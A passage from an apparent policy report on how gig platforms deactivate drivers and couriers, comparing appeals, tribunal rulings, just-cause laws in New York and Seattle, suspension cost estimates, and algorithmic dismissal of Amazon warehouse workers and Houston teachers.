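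Platforms could measure how much extra fraud would result from giving workers detailed reasons. Amazon promises written reasons to its drivers in Colorado, so it could check whether fraud there has risen faster than in neighbouring states. A platform could also send detailed notices to a random half of the drivers it flags and compare what happens in the two groups.

Passengers' identities are easiest to protect when many passengers contributed to the result. A driver can learn almost nothing about any one passenger from an average of 200 anonymous ratings, which is why the order to Ola was workable. With a single complaint, a driver who makes 20 trips a day can't easily identify the passenger from the date alone, but can from the street and the minute. If the accusation is speeding, the platform may be able to rely on a reliable speed record and leave the complaint out. If a passenger reports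 an assault, the driver will know who reported it from the accusation itself, so hiding the name doesn't protect the passenger. It would help more to keep the two from being matched again, hide the passenger's address in the driver's trip history, and forbid any contact.

Neutral review suits the details that remain secret. The EU's trade secrets directive offers a model from litigation. It allows judges to restrict secret documents to a small group that includes at least one person from each side and their lawyers, while everyone else gets a redacted version of the judgment. Similarly, a platform could let an independent examiner, bound to confidentiality, check the threshold or read the passenger's message within a few days. Without such an arrangement, secrecy can make errors impossible to find. Houston teachers made the same complaint when their school district judged them by secret scores.

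But an examiner who sees everything may still not know that the driver's second phone was at a repair shop. British judges dealt with a similar problem in terrorism cases, where the government showed secret evidence to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who then could not discuss it with the suspect. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that suspects under control orders must still be told enough about the allegations to give that lawyer effective instructions. For a driver, that minimum would normally include what he is accused of doing and roughly when, even if only the examiner sees the passenger's message or the fraud threshold.

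## Hearing the worker: appeals, reinstatement and lost pay

A driver who knows what he is accused of can respond, but that helps only if his response reaches someone who can restore his account. Depending on where he works, the person or body deciding his appeal may be the company's own staff, a panel with a neutral member, a private arbitrator or a public tribunal.

| Route | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Cost to the worker |
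|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company appeal | The company's staff | Its own records and whatever the driver sends | Days or weeks | No fee, but usually no work in the meantime |
| Panel in Washington State | A panel with a neutral member accepted by both sides | Records from the company and the driver | The law requires deadlines | The drivers' union prepares the case |
| Private arbitration | An arbitrator | Documents and testimony, usually in private | Unpredictable | A fee, which was $200 for Flex drivers in 2020 |
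| Australian tribunal | One public official, or a bench of three | Documents, and witnesses whom the other side can question | Eight and nine months in two cases below | The driver's own lawyer, unless a union provides one |

### Appealing to the company

Lyft's safety team contacts the complainant and any witnesses, checks messages and route data, and then decides. If the driver appeals, another member of the team reviews the evidence, according to Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers*. Lyft argues that complainants should not have to testify at a hearing. POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026) reported that Lyft says it phones drivers during an investigation and that Uber says people review every appeal.

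A second reviewer is a safeguard against a careless first reviewer, but helps less if the file itself is wrong, because both will read the same file. Gregory Hardin, who had driven for Uber for about two years, says the company flagged him for being logged in on another device after he bought a new iPhone, and removed him two weeks after the purchase. He wrote a long appeal and emailed repeatedly, but Uber did not reverse its decision. Uber's side of his case is not public, but a receipt for the phone would have been a good first thing to check.

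*Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a case in which Uber admitted a mistake. A single mother who drove for Uber near Chicago had sent it a temporary driving licence downloaded from a state website, and Uber decided it was fake. She rang about eight times and asked to show her licence in person, but staff told her she could appeal only electronically. She appealed and lost. A few days after a television station asked about her, Uber restored her account and paid her an estimate of three months' earnings. It insisted that a human, not AI, had made the mistake. If so, neither that person nor whoever handled her appeal seems to have checked with the state office that issued the licence.

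### Panels, and the Illinois law

In Washington State, drivers can challenge a deactivation before a panel that makes binding decisions and can award back pay. Seattle began protecting drivers from unwarranted deactivation in July 2021, and a state law replaced the city's rules for deactivations from January 2023 onward. The company and the drivers' union first try to settle a case informally. If they fail, it goes to the panel, which includes a neutral person who has experience in resolving disputes and whom both sides have accepted.

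The panel probably also affects cases it never hears, because a company that expects to lose in front of a neutral person has a reason to concede earlier. A company that decides workers' appeals itself loses little by refusing them.

Illinois may end up with something similar. *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reported that the state's governor signed a law in August 2026 that allows drivers to unionise and could lead to an appeals process. A union will be able to represent drivers who contest a removal. Tia Koonse of the University of California, Los Angeles, told POWER Orlando that appeals matter particularly while drivers are organising, because a company could deactivate one of them and frighten the rest.

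The law came out of a bargain over a proposed Chicago ordinance that would have set standard procedures for deactivation. According to an account by campaigners in The Nation (2025), Uber agreed to a path to bargaining rights for more than 100,000 drivers across the state on the condition that campaigners drop the ordinance. Drivers gave up a procedure the city might have imposed for the chance to negotiate one. That could be a good trade if the union becomes strong, but it does very little for a driver whom Uber removes before then.

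### Why the success rates differ so much

Published figures on reinstatement seem to contradict one another.

| Place | Who is counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2019 to July 2026 | More than 30,000 drivers removed from ride-hailing apps | About 3.5% reinstated |
| Texas | Platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey who said an algorithm had deactivated them, nearly a third of respondents | Nearly half later cleared |
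| Washington State | Deactivation decisions that drivers appealed | 80% overturned |

The Chicago figure comes from city data that Walk-Morris's publisher obtained. The Washington figure comes from a study of Seattle drivers that *FARESHARE* (Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) cites.

Much of the gap could be due to who appeals. Suppose a company removes 1,000 drivers, 50 of them appeal and 40 win. The company has reinstated 4% of the drivers it removed and lost 80% of the appeals. Both figures are correct, but we can't tell from them how many of the 950 drivers who never appealed had done anything wrong. Some will have been guilty, and others may have found different work or not known how to appeal. A union that helps drivers appeal may also put most of its effort into the cases it expects to win.

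It also matters who decides the appeal. The Washington companies knew that a panel could overrule them. NBC Chicago's *‘Heartbreaking': Rideshare drivers say they were suddenly deactivated, left jobless* describes a further obstacle in Chicago. When one company deactivates a driver, the city suspends the driver's licence to work for any of them. Ceresa Cohran, whose rating was 4.92, lost her Uber account in April 2024. It took her three weeks to find out that a passenger had accused her of spitting, which she denies. She switched to Lyft, which removed her two weeks later and told her it had no information about the incident. She sued, reached a settlement, and drives for Uber again.

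Chicago law provides for a hearing before the city permanently revokes a licence, but drivers say the immediate suspension leaves them with no clear way to appeal. An earlier batch of city data, for 2019 to 2024, shows that 20,659 drivers lost their licences this way and 3.7% of them, about 760 people, got them back.

The figures also cover different kinds of removal over different periods. Uber says it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, according to Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices*. The Texas workers were asked whether they had ever been deactivated, and their answers may include short suspensions. At a steady rate of 2% every six months, about 18% of drivers would be deactivated within five years, so the two figures differ less than they appear to.

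The Texas survey attracted workers with a grievance. It may also have missed people who permanently lost their accounts and left platform work, which would make the share of workers who were cleared look too high.

The Chicago data therefore do not show that companies were right about the other 96.5%. Knowles and Green's station found that alleged fake documents or information accounted for just under 20% of the city's deactivations in 2024 and more than 41% in early 2026. The increase might reflect more fraud or more false flags, and the data do not separate valid removals from mistaken ones.

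### Australia's tribunal

Australia has gone further than most countries in giving self-employed drivers a public hearing. To qualify, a worker must be "employee-like". This means they do platform work as a contractor and have at least two of three disadvantages: low bargaining power, pay no better than an employee's for comparable work, and little authority over how they do the job. They must also have worked regularly through the platform for at least six months and earn less than a set limit. They have 21 days to apply, though the tribunal can extend this in exceptional circumstances.

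The six-month rule can exclude people with irregular shifts. In 2026 the tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, dismissed a claim by an Amazon Flex driver who did not meet it, according to Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026).

A platform must follow the Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which works roughly like this:

1. The platform warns the worker, unless the conduct is serious enough to justify suspending them immediately.
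2. It sends a preliminary notice with its reasons and allows a reasonable time to reply.
3. If the worker asks to talk, it provides a representative, and the worker can bring a supporter.
4. A human considers the reply, and the platform makes any further inquiries that the reply reasonably calls for.
5. The platform sends its final decision.

A removal that complied with the code cannot be unfair. If the platform broke the code, the Commission considers whether there was a valid reason for the removal, along with anything else it finds relevant. The platform has to prove that the worker probably did what it alleges, and a reasonable belief is not enough. But if it proves serious misconduct, it wins even if it ignored the code.

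The Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025) shows how much a short conversation can matter. Bandameeda was a Flex driver with about 22,000 deliveries and Amazon's top standing. On 4 April 2025 he was delivering an envelope slightly too big for the letterbox. The front door was open. He called out twice, and a man inside answered with something like "yeah, drop it inside". Bandameeda took a few steps in, left the envelope on a table and photographed it. The customer, who had been out, saw the picture and complained that a driver had been in the house.

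Amazon suspended him on 7 April and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied within two hours, in poor English, and gave the phone numbers of his wife and a friend, but nobody rang them. Less than 24 hours after the first email, Amazon sent him a final notice that did not mention his reply. He kept writing to ask for a call.

Amazon argued that the driver had never requested a discussion, an argument the commissioner called "disingenuous". Its only witness was a company lawyer who had not taken part in the decision and had no first-hand knowledge of what the reviewers had done. The commissioner was not satisfied that any human had considered the driver's reply. This is close to the Amsterdam court's reasoning about Uber's office in Kraków, although the duty is much more explicit in the Australian code.

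Amazon did have a rule against entering homes "under any circumstances", but it was one bullet point in a linked document of about ten pages. The commissioner thought the rule generally reasonable but found that it conflicted with others that apply to every delivery. Drivers must not leave parcels exposed to the wind or visible from the street, and they must follow customers' instructions. Bandameeda had made a sensible choice between these rules. Amazon also relied on earlier "warnings", but these were mostly automated notices with generic feedback, and Bandameeda had successfully challenged at least six. In December, eight months after his removal, the commissioner ordered Amazon to take him back and restore his lost pay.

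In April 2026 a three-member bench decided the case of Umair Ayyub, the Uber Eats rider from Canberra whose rating had dropped below 85%. HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* reports that 20 of his last 100 ratings were negative, nine of them without any explanation. It also reports that customers and merchants rated only 7.2% of deliveries. If that rate held for Ayyub, his last 100 ratings came from about 1,400 deliveries.

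Uber introduced the threshold in late 2024 but told him about it only in February 2025, and it counted ratings from before then. His new ratings after the final warning averaged 85.7%, above the target, but the old ones kept his running score below it. Software handled everything up to the preliminary notice. Reviewers in the Philippines or India then read his reply, but they could consider only five prescribed matters, which did not include Canberra's parking and apartment buildings.

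The bench held that the code requires "a human actor" to weigh the relevant considerations. Reviewers can't do that if they aren't allowed to consider a driver's best argument, even if they read it carefully. The ruling departed from two earlier decisions that accepted the 85% threshold. The drivers in those cases had represented themselves, while Ayyub had a union and a barrister who raised points missing from the earlier cases. Workers who can get expert help may therefore have an advantage even in a public tribunal.

 

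A driver named Anwar was less successful. Uber removed him in September 2025 after four passengers complained that he was rude and aggressive. He lost at the Commission and could not get permission to appeal. In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed his challenge and ordered him to pay costs, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver's challenge to deactivation* (2026). He had prepared his submissions with a large language model, and the court attributed the misconceptions in his argument to the model.

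According to So, the driver accused of speeding did better, partly because the passengers who had complained did not give evidence. Platforms that have to prove misconduct must either ask passengers to testify or risk losing.

### Working out lost pay

Mohammad Shareef Hotak, an Uber driver in Adelaide, lost his account on 8 April 2025 after a passenger accused him of threatening them with a baseball bat. He had reported the incident to the police himself, denied having a weapon and said the passengers had assaulted him. Uber restored his account 41 days later, just before responding to his claim, and then argued that the tribunal had nothing left to remedy. In *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission bench disagreed and held that he should also get his lost pay.

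If Uber had won, a platform could have removed drivers on weak evidence, restored the few who sued, and paid nothing for the weeks in between. The bench's method, which the commissioner later used for Bandameeda, is

lost pay = expected platform earnings − replacement earnings − expenses avoided.

Replacement earnings reduce the lost pay owed only if the worker would not otherwise have done that work. For example, earnings from a weekend job the worker already had do not reduce it.

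In Washington, lost pay is calculated from the driver's average daily earnings in the 12 weeks before deactivation, with 12% interest added. If the platform neither supplies the earnings data nor accepts the driver's, a fixed daily amount, originally $200, applies instead.

Suppose a driver earned $12,600 in those 12 weeks, or $150 a day over 84 days, and then lost 60 days.

| Method | Calculation | Amount |
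|---|---|---|
| 12-week average | 60 × $150 | $9,000 |
| The same, with simple interest for six months | $9,000 + $540 | $9,540 |
| Fixed daily amount | 60 × $200 | $12,000 |
| Australian method, with $2,400 from a temporary job and $1,500 saved on fuel | $9,000 − $2,400 − $1,500 | $5,100 |

If the driver worked on 60 of the 84 days, the average is $210 per working day, and multiplying that by 60 calendar days would overstate the loss by $3,600. An average can also be too low, as it would be for someone who was ill for a month beforehand.

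Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built FareShare with Washington's largest ride-hailing union to estimate deactivated drivers' lost pay. Union staff had been copying earnings from screenshots into spreadsheets. The tool could cut the time needed to collect a driver's earnings from 25 minutes to two and a half, and the time needed to write the report from two or three hours to two minutes. It attracted 178 sign-ups in three months, though that figure doesn't show how much money drivers recovered. Security warnings from the platforms alarmed some drivers, which is understandable if they had lost their accounts over a suspicious login.

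Back pay based on average past earnings does not cover the other losses a worker can suffer after deactivation. Cohran's car was repossessed and she almost lost her house. The Australian tribunal can restore lost pay but cannot award compensation beyond that.

### Arbitration

In the United States, a driver's contract may require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a judge. The Federal Arbitration Act generally binds workers to such agreements, but it exempts transport workers engaged in interstate commerce (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates U.S. Supreme Court Decision Upholding Workers’ Rights*, 2026).

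Arbitration can be quicker than court for one person, but it works poorly for thousands. FreightWaves' *15k+ Flex drivers file arbitration claims against Amazon in 3 states* reported that lawyers had filed 16,320 individual claims over pay and employment status and had taken nine of them to a final hearing.

In January 2026 a California appeals court held that Flex drivers fall within the exemption even if they never leave the state. Amazon had argued that many parcels were "at rest" once they reached a local warehouse. *Amazon Last-Mile Drivers in California Exempt From Arbitration* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that the judges rejected this argument and treated the last few miles as part of an interstate trip. The six drivers in the case had sued over being misclassified, they said, as contractors, not over being removed. *Calif. Panel Won't Publish Amazon Drivers Arbitration Ruling* (Spezzamonte,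 2026) reports that the court later declined to publish the opinion. That greatly limits its use as a precedent in California.

In May, the US Supreme Court set a stronger precedent by unanimously exempting a driver whose deliveries were all within Colorado. Bloomberg Government's *Justices’ Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026) predicts that this will help Flex drivers, but is less certain about people who deliver for Instacart or DoorDash. Restaurant meals seldom cross state lines on their way to the customer, and most Uber rides are local.

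Even a driver who avoids arbitration needs a legal claim. A court can enforce a contract or an anti-discrimination law, but in most American states no law requires a platform to have a good reason for removing a contractor.

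## Requiring a good reason: just-cause laws and the safety objection

Just cause is a legal standard that allows a company to remove a worker only for a proven and sufficient reason. It prevents a platform from removing a driver over something trivial, which notice, reasons and an appeal do not do by themselves. Many American union contracts include the standard, and New York City extended it to fast food workers in 2021, according to NELP's *In Support of Int. No. 1332-2025*. The city has since passed similar laws for ride-hailing drivers and delivery workers, but the companies are challenging both laws in court.

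### What a company has to prove

The drivers' law is Local Law 52 of 2026. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the administrative code* (2026), a bill that follows the city law almost section by section, sets out the test for just cause. A driver gives the company just cause by committing egregious misconduct, by failing to do the job satisfactorily, or by other misconduct that demonstrably and materially harms the company's legitimate business interests. Whoever decides the case must consider seven questions. The law doesn't cover parcel couriers, but the case of Stephen Normandin, the Flex driver who met locked gates in Phoenix, shows how the questions work.

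| Question | Normandin's case |
|---|---|
| Did the worker know the rule and the possible penalty, or should he have? | He knew he had a rating, but drivers don't know at what point Amazon removes them |
| Does the rule serve safe and efficient operations? | Yes, customers should get their parcels |
| Did the company provide relevant training? | Its instructions were to use an office that was closed |
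| Is the rule reasonable, and does the company apply it consistently? | Only other drivers' records could show this |
| Did the company investigate fairly? | A fair investigation would have asked about the gates |
| Is removal a proportionate response, given the worker's history? | He had almost four years of excellent ratings |
| Did the worker do it? | He did fail to deliver some parcels |

Amazon has a good case on accuracy, because the failed deliveries were real, but Normandin has the stronger case on most of the other questions.

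The decision-maker weighs these questions together, so a company could win despite poor training. Other requirements are stricter. Except in cases of egregious misconduct, the company must already have tried progressive discipline, such as a warning or further training, under a written policy the driver had received. Warnings more than a year old don't count. The company also has to prove just cause on the balance of probabilities, and can't rely on a reason it left out of its notice.

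### New York City's law for drivers

Council Member Shekar Krishnan introduced the bill in February 2024, and the council passed it on 18 December 2025 by 40 votes to seven, with one abstention (intro.nyc, *NYC Council Introduction 276*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office, arguing that it would create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy (amNewYork, *‘Unfair deactivation’ ban bill designed to protect NYC rideshare drivers*). The council overrode the veto in January by 46 votes to five (Khafagy, *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards*, 2026).

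To remove a driver after their first 30 days, Uber or Lyft would need just cause, a genuine economic reason or a legal obligation. A removal for cause normally requires 14 days' notice. An economic layoff requires 120 days' notice, and the company must lay off its newest drivers first. Drivers who win their cases can regain their accounts and receive back pay.

Drivers can complain to the city or bring their own claims. In its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026), the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it expects virtually all private claims to go to arbitration, because Uber and Lyft's contracts require it.

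Uber sued on 9 June 2026 and Lyft a day later. They argued that the law violated their rights to due process and free speech and would keep dangerous drivers on the road. They also objected that a lack of 14 days' notice alone might force them to rehire drivers removed since 2019, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026).

The city reads the law differently. Under its proposed rules, a driver whom the company removed for just cause but with a defective notice would get $500 and no reinstatement, provided the company had corrected the notice. Drivers removed in the seven years before the law's start date could ask for their accounts back, but not for back pay. The companies have a better complaint about these old cases, because they would have to prove what happened on, say, a trip in 2019, perhaps after deleting the records. Under the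 proposed rules, the decision-maker would have to take routine deletion into account, which only partly solves the problem.

### The injunction

On 21 July, a week before the law was due to take effect, Judge Gregory Woods issued a preliminary injunction against it. He relied on the Contracts Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids states, and therefore cities, to impair existing contracts. Courts can't apply it literally, since most labour laws change somebody's contract. In an earlier case about food delivery platforms, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2023), Woods considered three things:

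1. whether the law substantially impairs a contract;
2. whether it has a significant and legitimate public purpose;
3. whether its means are reasonable and necessary.

Uber and Lyft were likely to show that the drivers' law "substantially impairs" their contracts, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft* (2026). The decisive point seems to have been the judge's view, quoted in Wiessner's *Uber, Lyft Win Court Block on NYC Law* (2026), that the law probably protects "a narrow class of drivers" and does not advance a broader social or economic interest. Courts look for a broad interest so that legislatures don't rewrite private contracts as a favour to one group.

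The class is narrow if it includes only drivers who are wrongly removed. By its own figures, Uber permanently removes few drivers, and presumably only some of those wrongly. But any driver can lose an account, and Krishnan put the number of drivers at almost 100,000. Every law against unfair dismissal similarly covers everyone in the job, though only a few people need it in any one year.

The injunction rests on a prediction about who will win, so the city could still prevail. It could also try a narrower law. The Contracts Clause protects only contracts that predate a law, so a version limited to later agreements might survive, though it would leave out current drivers until they accepted new terms. The state bill would face the same problem, because the clause binds states too.

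The case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law* reports that a group of unions and workers' rights advocates has asked the court to lift the block on the law, which was still on hold in early November. Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that the same court has ruled that another city law, which would make delivery apps share customer data with restaurants, violates the First Amendment. That ruling may encourage Uber and Lyft to press their free speech argument, although telling a driver why he lost his work is rather different from giving another business a list of customers.

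### The law for delivery workers

The council passed the delivery workers' bill on the same day as the drivers' bill, and Adams let it stand. The council had weakened the bill before passing it. Streetsblog NYC's *At Last* explains that the original version also covered lockouts, in which an app temporarily stops a worker from signing in. The bill's supporters fear that companies will now use lockouts instead.

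Uber's spokesman said at the time, "We are not opposed to 1332" (the bill's number), according to CBS News' *New York City Council expected to pass bill offering protections*. On 28 October 2026, Uber, Instacart and Amazon sued to stop the resulting law, Local Law 34, from taking effect in January. They say it interferes with their right to decide who may use their apps, according to *Mamdani Administration Battling Yet Another Suit By Delivery Apps Fighting Worker Protections* (Lebowitz, 2026).

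The delivery workers' law probably requires 120 days' notice only for layoffs, though news reports say it applies to any permanent removal. Amazon calls the two city laws "nearly identical", and the drivers' law requires 120 days' notice for layoffs but only 14 for misconduct or poor performance. The difference affects how reasonable the law looks, because four months' notice for a courier who steals parcels would be very hard to defend.

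The companies also object that giving reasons would help fraudsters and expose customers who complain. Amazon describes deactivations as rare. Its reported rate of 2.9% is about 2,100 of its 73,400 Flex workers, and Instacart's rate of about 5% is roughly 600 of 12,000.

Delivery workers make their own safety argument. Los Deliveristas Unidos, a group of New York couriers, says companies use the threat of deactivation to make them ride faster and complete more orders. If so, job security could prevent some crashes. If the law takes effect, the city could test this by comparing couriers' crash rates before and after.

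### Seattle's ordinance

Seattle passed its deactivation law in August 2023. The Seattle City Council (2023) called it the first to cover people who do delivery and other personal services through apps. (Washington's ride-hailing drivers already had the panels described earlier.) Companies must give these workers notice, records and human review of every deactivation, and must have a written deactivation policy reasonably related to the company's "safe and efficient operations".

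The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test. One is removing a worker solely because of a number derived from customer ratings, which would rule out the 85% threshold that Uber Eats applied to its rider in Canberra. New York's drivers' law has no such list, so a driver there would have to argue that a ratings threshold was unreasonable in their own case.

Uber and Instacart sued shortly before the ordinance took effect in January 2025. They argued that it forced them to speak by making them write policies on the city's terms, and that the phrase "reasonably related" was too vague. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026) and refused to block the law. Two of the three judges held that the ordinance regulates the conduct of removing workers and that any effect on speech is incidental.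 Judge Bennett agreed that the ordinance was not too vague, but he thought the written policy was compelled speech and would have sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider.

The ruling gives New York only limited help because Uber and Instacart challenged the rules about written policies, not the ban on unwarranted deactivations, and did not appeal under the Contracts Clause. Both courts could therefore be right, since one rejected a free speech challenge and the other accepted a contract challenge. Seattle's win also wasn't final. A stay that the city and the companies had agreed to remained in place during the appeals, and the companies asked the court to reconsider, which Seattle opposed, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*.

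### The safety objection

A passenger who reports an assault was often alone in the car with the driver. There may be no recording, and the trip record may look ordinary even if he attacked her. She may not want to describe it again to an arbitrator. A company that believes her could fail to prove its case and have to take him back. If he attacks someone else, back pay for a wrongly removed driver will seem a small amount that the company should have been willing to pay.

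Notice could make this worse, because a dangerous driver given 14 days' notice would keep carrying passengers during that time, knowing that one of them had complained. The companies also have reason to fear removing too few drivers. On 1 June 2026, Uber faced 3,571 lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco that accused drivers of sexual misconduct, and Lyft faced 54, according to BNN Bloomberg.

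The distinction between interim suspension and final removal makes the objection to notice much weaker. Under New York's law, a block counts as a deactivation only once it has lasted 72 consecutive hours, or a total of 168 hours within a year. Uber could therefore block an accused driver within minutes of a complaint and investigate for three days before it had to give any notice.

It could also remove him without advance notice for egregious misconduct, which the state bill defines as unlawful discrimination or conduct that poses an imminent danger, including violence, threats, sexual harassment and sexual assault. Account sharing and repeated fraud would not require advance notice either. The company would have to give him written reasons within five days of the deactivation. If it blocked him at noon on a Monday, the block would become a deactivation on Thursday, and the reasons would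 be due by the following Tuesday.

The city's proposed rules would also exempt any driver whom the company reasonably considers an unreasonable risk to public health or safety. This exception would cover a driver with several credible complaints of speeding. But it doesn't appear in the state bill, and a court might ask whether the city's agency had the power to add it.

Seattle's definition of egregious misconduct is also broad. It covers endangering a person or animal, intentionally causing economic harm, and threatening, harassing or abusing someone. *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources* says companies must give notice before "most" deactivations. Australia's code also allows immediate suspension for serious conduct.

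Passengers' privacy is harder to settle. A New York notice must include the date, times and place of the trip, which can identify the passenger. The proposed rules let the company black out identifying details if it reasonably believes the driver "will harm" the passenger, but the city's own explanation refers to cases where disclosure "could result in harm". The second test is much easier to meet and more sensible, because few companies could honestly predict that a particular driver will attack someone.

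The exceptions can also hurt drivers. Face-recognition software can easily flag account sharing by mistake, and New York would let companies remove drivers for account sharing without warning. A driver could still challenge the removal, and the company would have to prove the accusation, but by then he would have lost income.

### When suspension is worth its cost

Suppose a platform has to decide whether an accused driver may keep working while it investigates. If *p* is the probability that the accusation is true, each day of suspension is worthwhile if

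*p* × (expected daily harm from a guilty driver) > (1 − *p*) × (an innocent driver's daily earnings).

This calculation includes the losses of passengers and innocent drivers, which a platform's own calculation leaves out. The figures are invented. An innocent driver loses $150 a day, and a guilty driver's lost earnings don't count. A driver who has assaulted a passenger has a 1 in 500 chance of assaulting another on any working day. If we put the harm of an assault at $500,000, the expected harm is $1,000 a day.

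| Accusation | Probability that it is true | Daily harm if true | Expected daily cost of letting the driver work | Expected daily cost of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault | 30% | $1,000 | $300 | $105 |
| Account sharing, after one failed face check | 49% | $100 | $49 | $77 |
| Poor service | 80% | $5 | $4 | $30 |

The platform should suspend the driver accused of assault even though he is probably innocent. It should let the driver accused of poor service keep working, although that accusation is probably true, because waiting does little harm. Account sharing is a closer case. Suspension would be better if an unvetted driver caused more than about $156 of expected harm a day, but a video call within the hour would be better than debating that figure.

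None of this yet justifies a final removal. Suppose 100 drivers are accused of assault and 30 of them are guilty. A 14-day investigation clears 80% of the innocent drivers but also 10% of the guilty ones. An innocent driver who loses their account needs 90 days to find equally good work, and we count the harm from guilty drivers over the same 90 days.

| Policy | Harm to passengers | Innocent drivers' losses | Total |
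|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all 100 without investigating | $0 | $945,000 | $945,000 |
| Let them work for 14 days, then act on the findings | $648,000 | $159,600 | $807,600 |
| Suspend them for 14 days, then act on the findings | $228,000 | $306,600 | $534,600 |

Suspending drivers and then investigating costs the least, even with 100 investigations at $500 each. Most of the innocent drivers get their accounts back, and almost none of the guilty ones return to work.

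It would be fairer still to pay drivers during the suspension. The state bill splits the cost between the driver and the company. If the company can't substantiate an accusation of egregious misconduct, back pay starts only 15 days after the deactivation, so a wrongly accused driver who earns $150 a day would lose about $2,250. This delay removes a financial reason for the company to hesitate over a suspension, but also a reason to finish investigating in the first two weeks.

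The result depends heavily on how well the investigation works. If it clears half of the guilty drivers instead of a tenth, suspension and investigation cost about $1.45 million, more than removing all 100. The safety objection is strongest when the only evidence is two people's conflicting accounts, because an investigator may often be unable to tell who is lying, and a company that must prove its case will sometimes have to reinstate a guilty driver.

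This risk is smaller when passengers who don't know each other make similar complaints, which are much stronger evidence than a single complaint. The city's proposed rules also let a company add reasons to its notice if it learns more while investigating. Some risk remains, and a just-cause law makes passengers bear part of it, but removing every accused driver would give dishonest passengers great power over drivers. Cities already accept a similar risk with unionised bus drivers, although a bus driver is seldom alone with one passenger and many buses have cameras. A camera in the car would give a platform evidence in cases where it now has none, but it would also record drivers and passengers all day.

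## Dismissing employees: productivity scores, layoffs and teachers

If New York's law for ride-hailing drivers takes effect, Uber drivers there will have a protection that most American employees lack. In every state except Montana, employment is at will unless a contract or statute provides otherwise. This means an employer can dismiss someone at any time, for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid.

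Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner breaks and software records her as idle for 40 minutes. If her employer dismisses her for idleness, the mistake alone gives her no legal claim, even if she can prove it. A union contract might help her, but otherwise she usually has to show that the employer broke a specific law, such as one against discrimination or punishing workers for organising.

### Amazon's warehouses

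In a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that hears complaints about unfair labour practices, a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed "hundreds" of workers at one site in just over a year for missing productivity quotas. Lecher's *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (2019), an article in The Verge, made the letter public the following April. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* put the number at about 300 full-time workers in Baltimore, roughly a tenth of the warehouse's workforce.

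Amazon measured how fast people scanned packages and how long they paused between scans, which it called "time off task". If a worker was too slow or paused for too long, the system produced a warning. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* says a manager who was satisfied with the worker's explanation could stop the warning from going out. The letter said the system automatically fired the worker after several warnings, and it described the whole process as working "without input from supervisors".

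Amazon then told reporters that it was "absolutely not true that employees are terminated through an automatic system" and that it coached people who fell short. According to Digital Journal, a spokesperson confirmed that about 300 people in Baltimore had "turned over" for productivity reasons and said that dismissals there had fallen over two years.

Each account suited its audience. The labour board often has to decide whether a supervisor punished someone for organising, and an employer has a good defence if no supervisor was involved. The public was more likely to object to a machine dismissing people. The letter is probably the better evidence because misleading a federal agency is risky, but managers could stop a warning, so the process was not entirely automatic. It would help to know how often they did so.

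Amazon disclosed more records in a later labour board case, about a worker it had dismissed in New York in April 2020. Truthout's *In a year, Amazon disciplined workers 13,000 times at now-unionized warehouse* reports that the records show some 13,000 disciplinary notices in one year at a warehouse with about 5,300 workers, an average of about 2.5 per worker. One reason for discipline was reaching only 94% of a quota. A worker who scans at exactly the required rate will end a ten-hour shift at 94% if she is away from her station for 36 minutes, which a few trips to a distant toilet could take.

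A California law in force since 2022 requires warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing and bars them from punishing anyone for missing a quota that leaves no time for breaks or the toilet. Quotas must also allow time to walk to the toilet and back, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas.

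These laws regulate the quota but not the rest of the process. They help a worker whose rate fell because she took toilet breaks, but not one whose rate fell because her scanner was broken, since the quota itself may have been reasonable.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's teachers had much stronger rights than Amazon's warehouse workers. They were public employees, and most had contracts that gave them a constitutionally protected interest in their jobs, so the school district owed them due process. From 2011 to 2015 the district rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. In 2014 their union sued on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

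EVAAS is a "value-added" model, which tries to estimate how much a teacher contributed to students' progress. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) explains roughly how it worked. SAS compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for that grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result:

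index = (growth of the teacher's students − average growth) / standard error.

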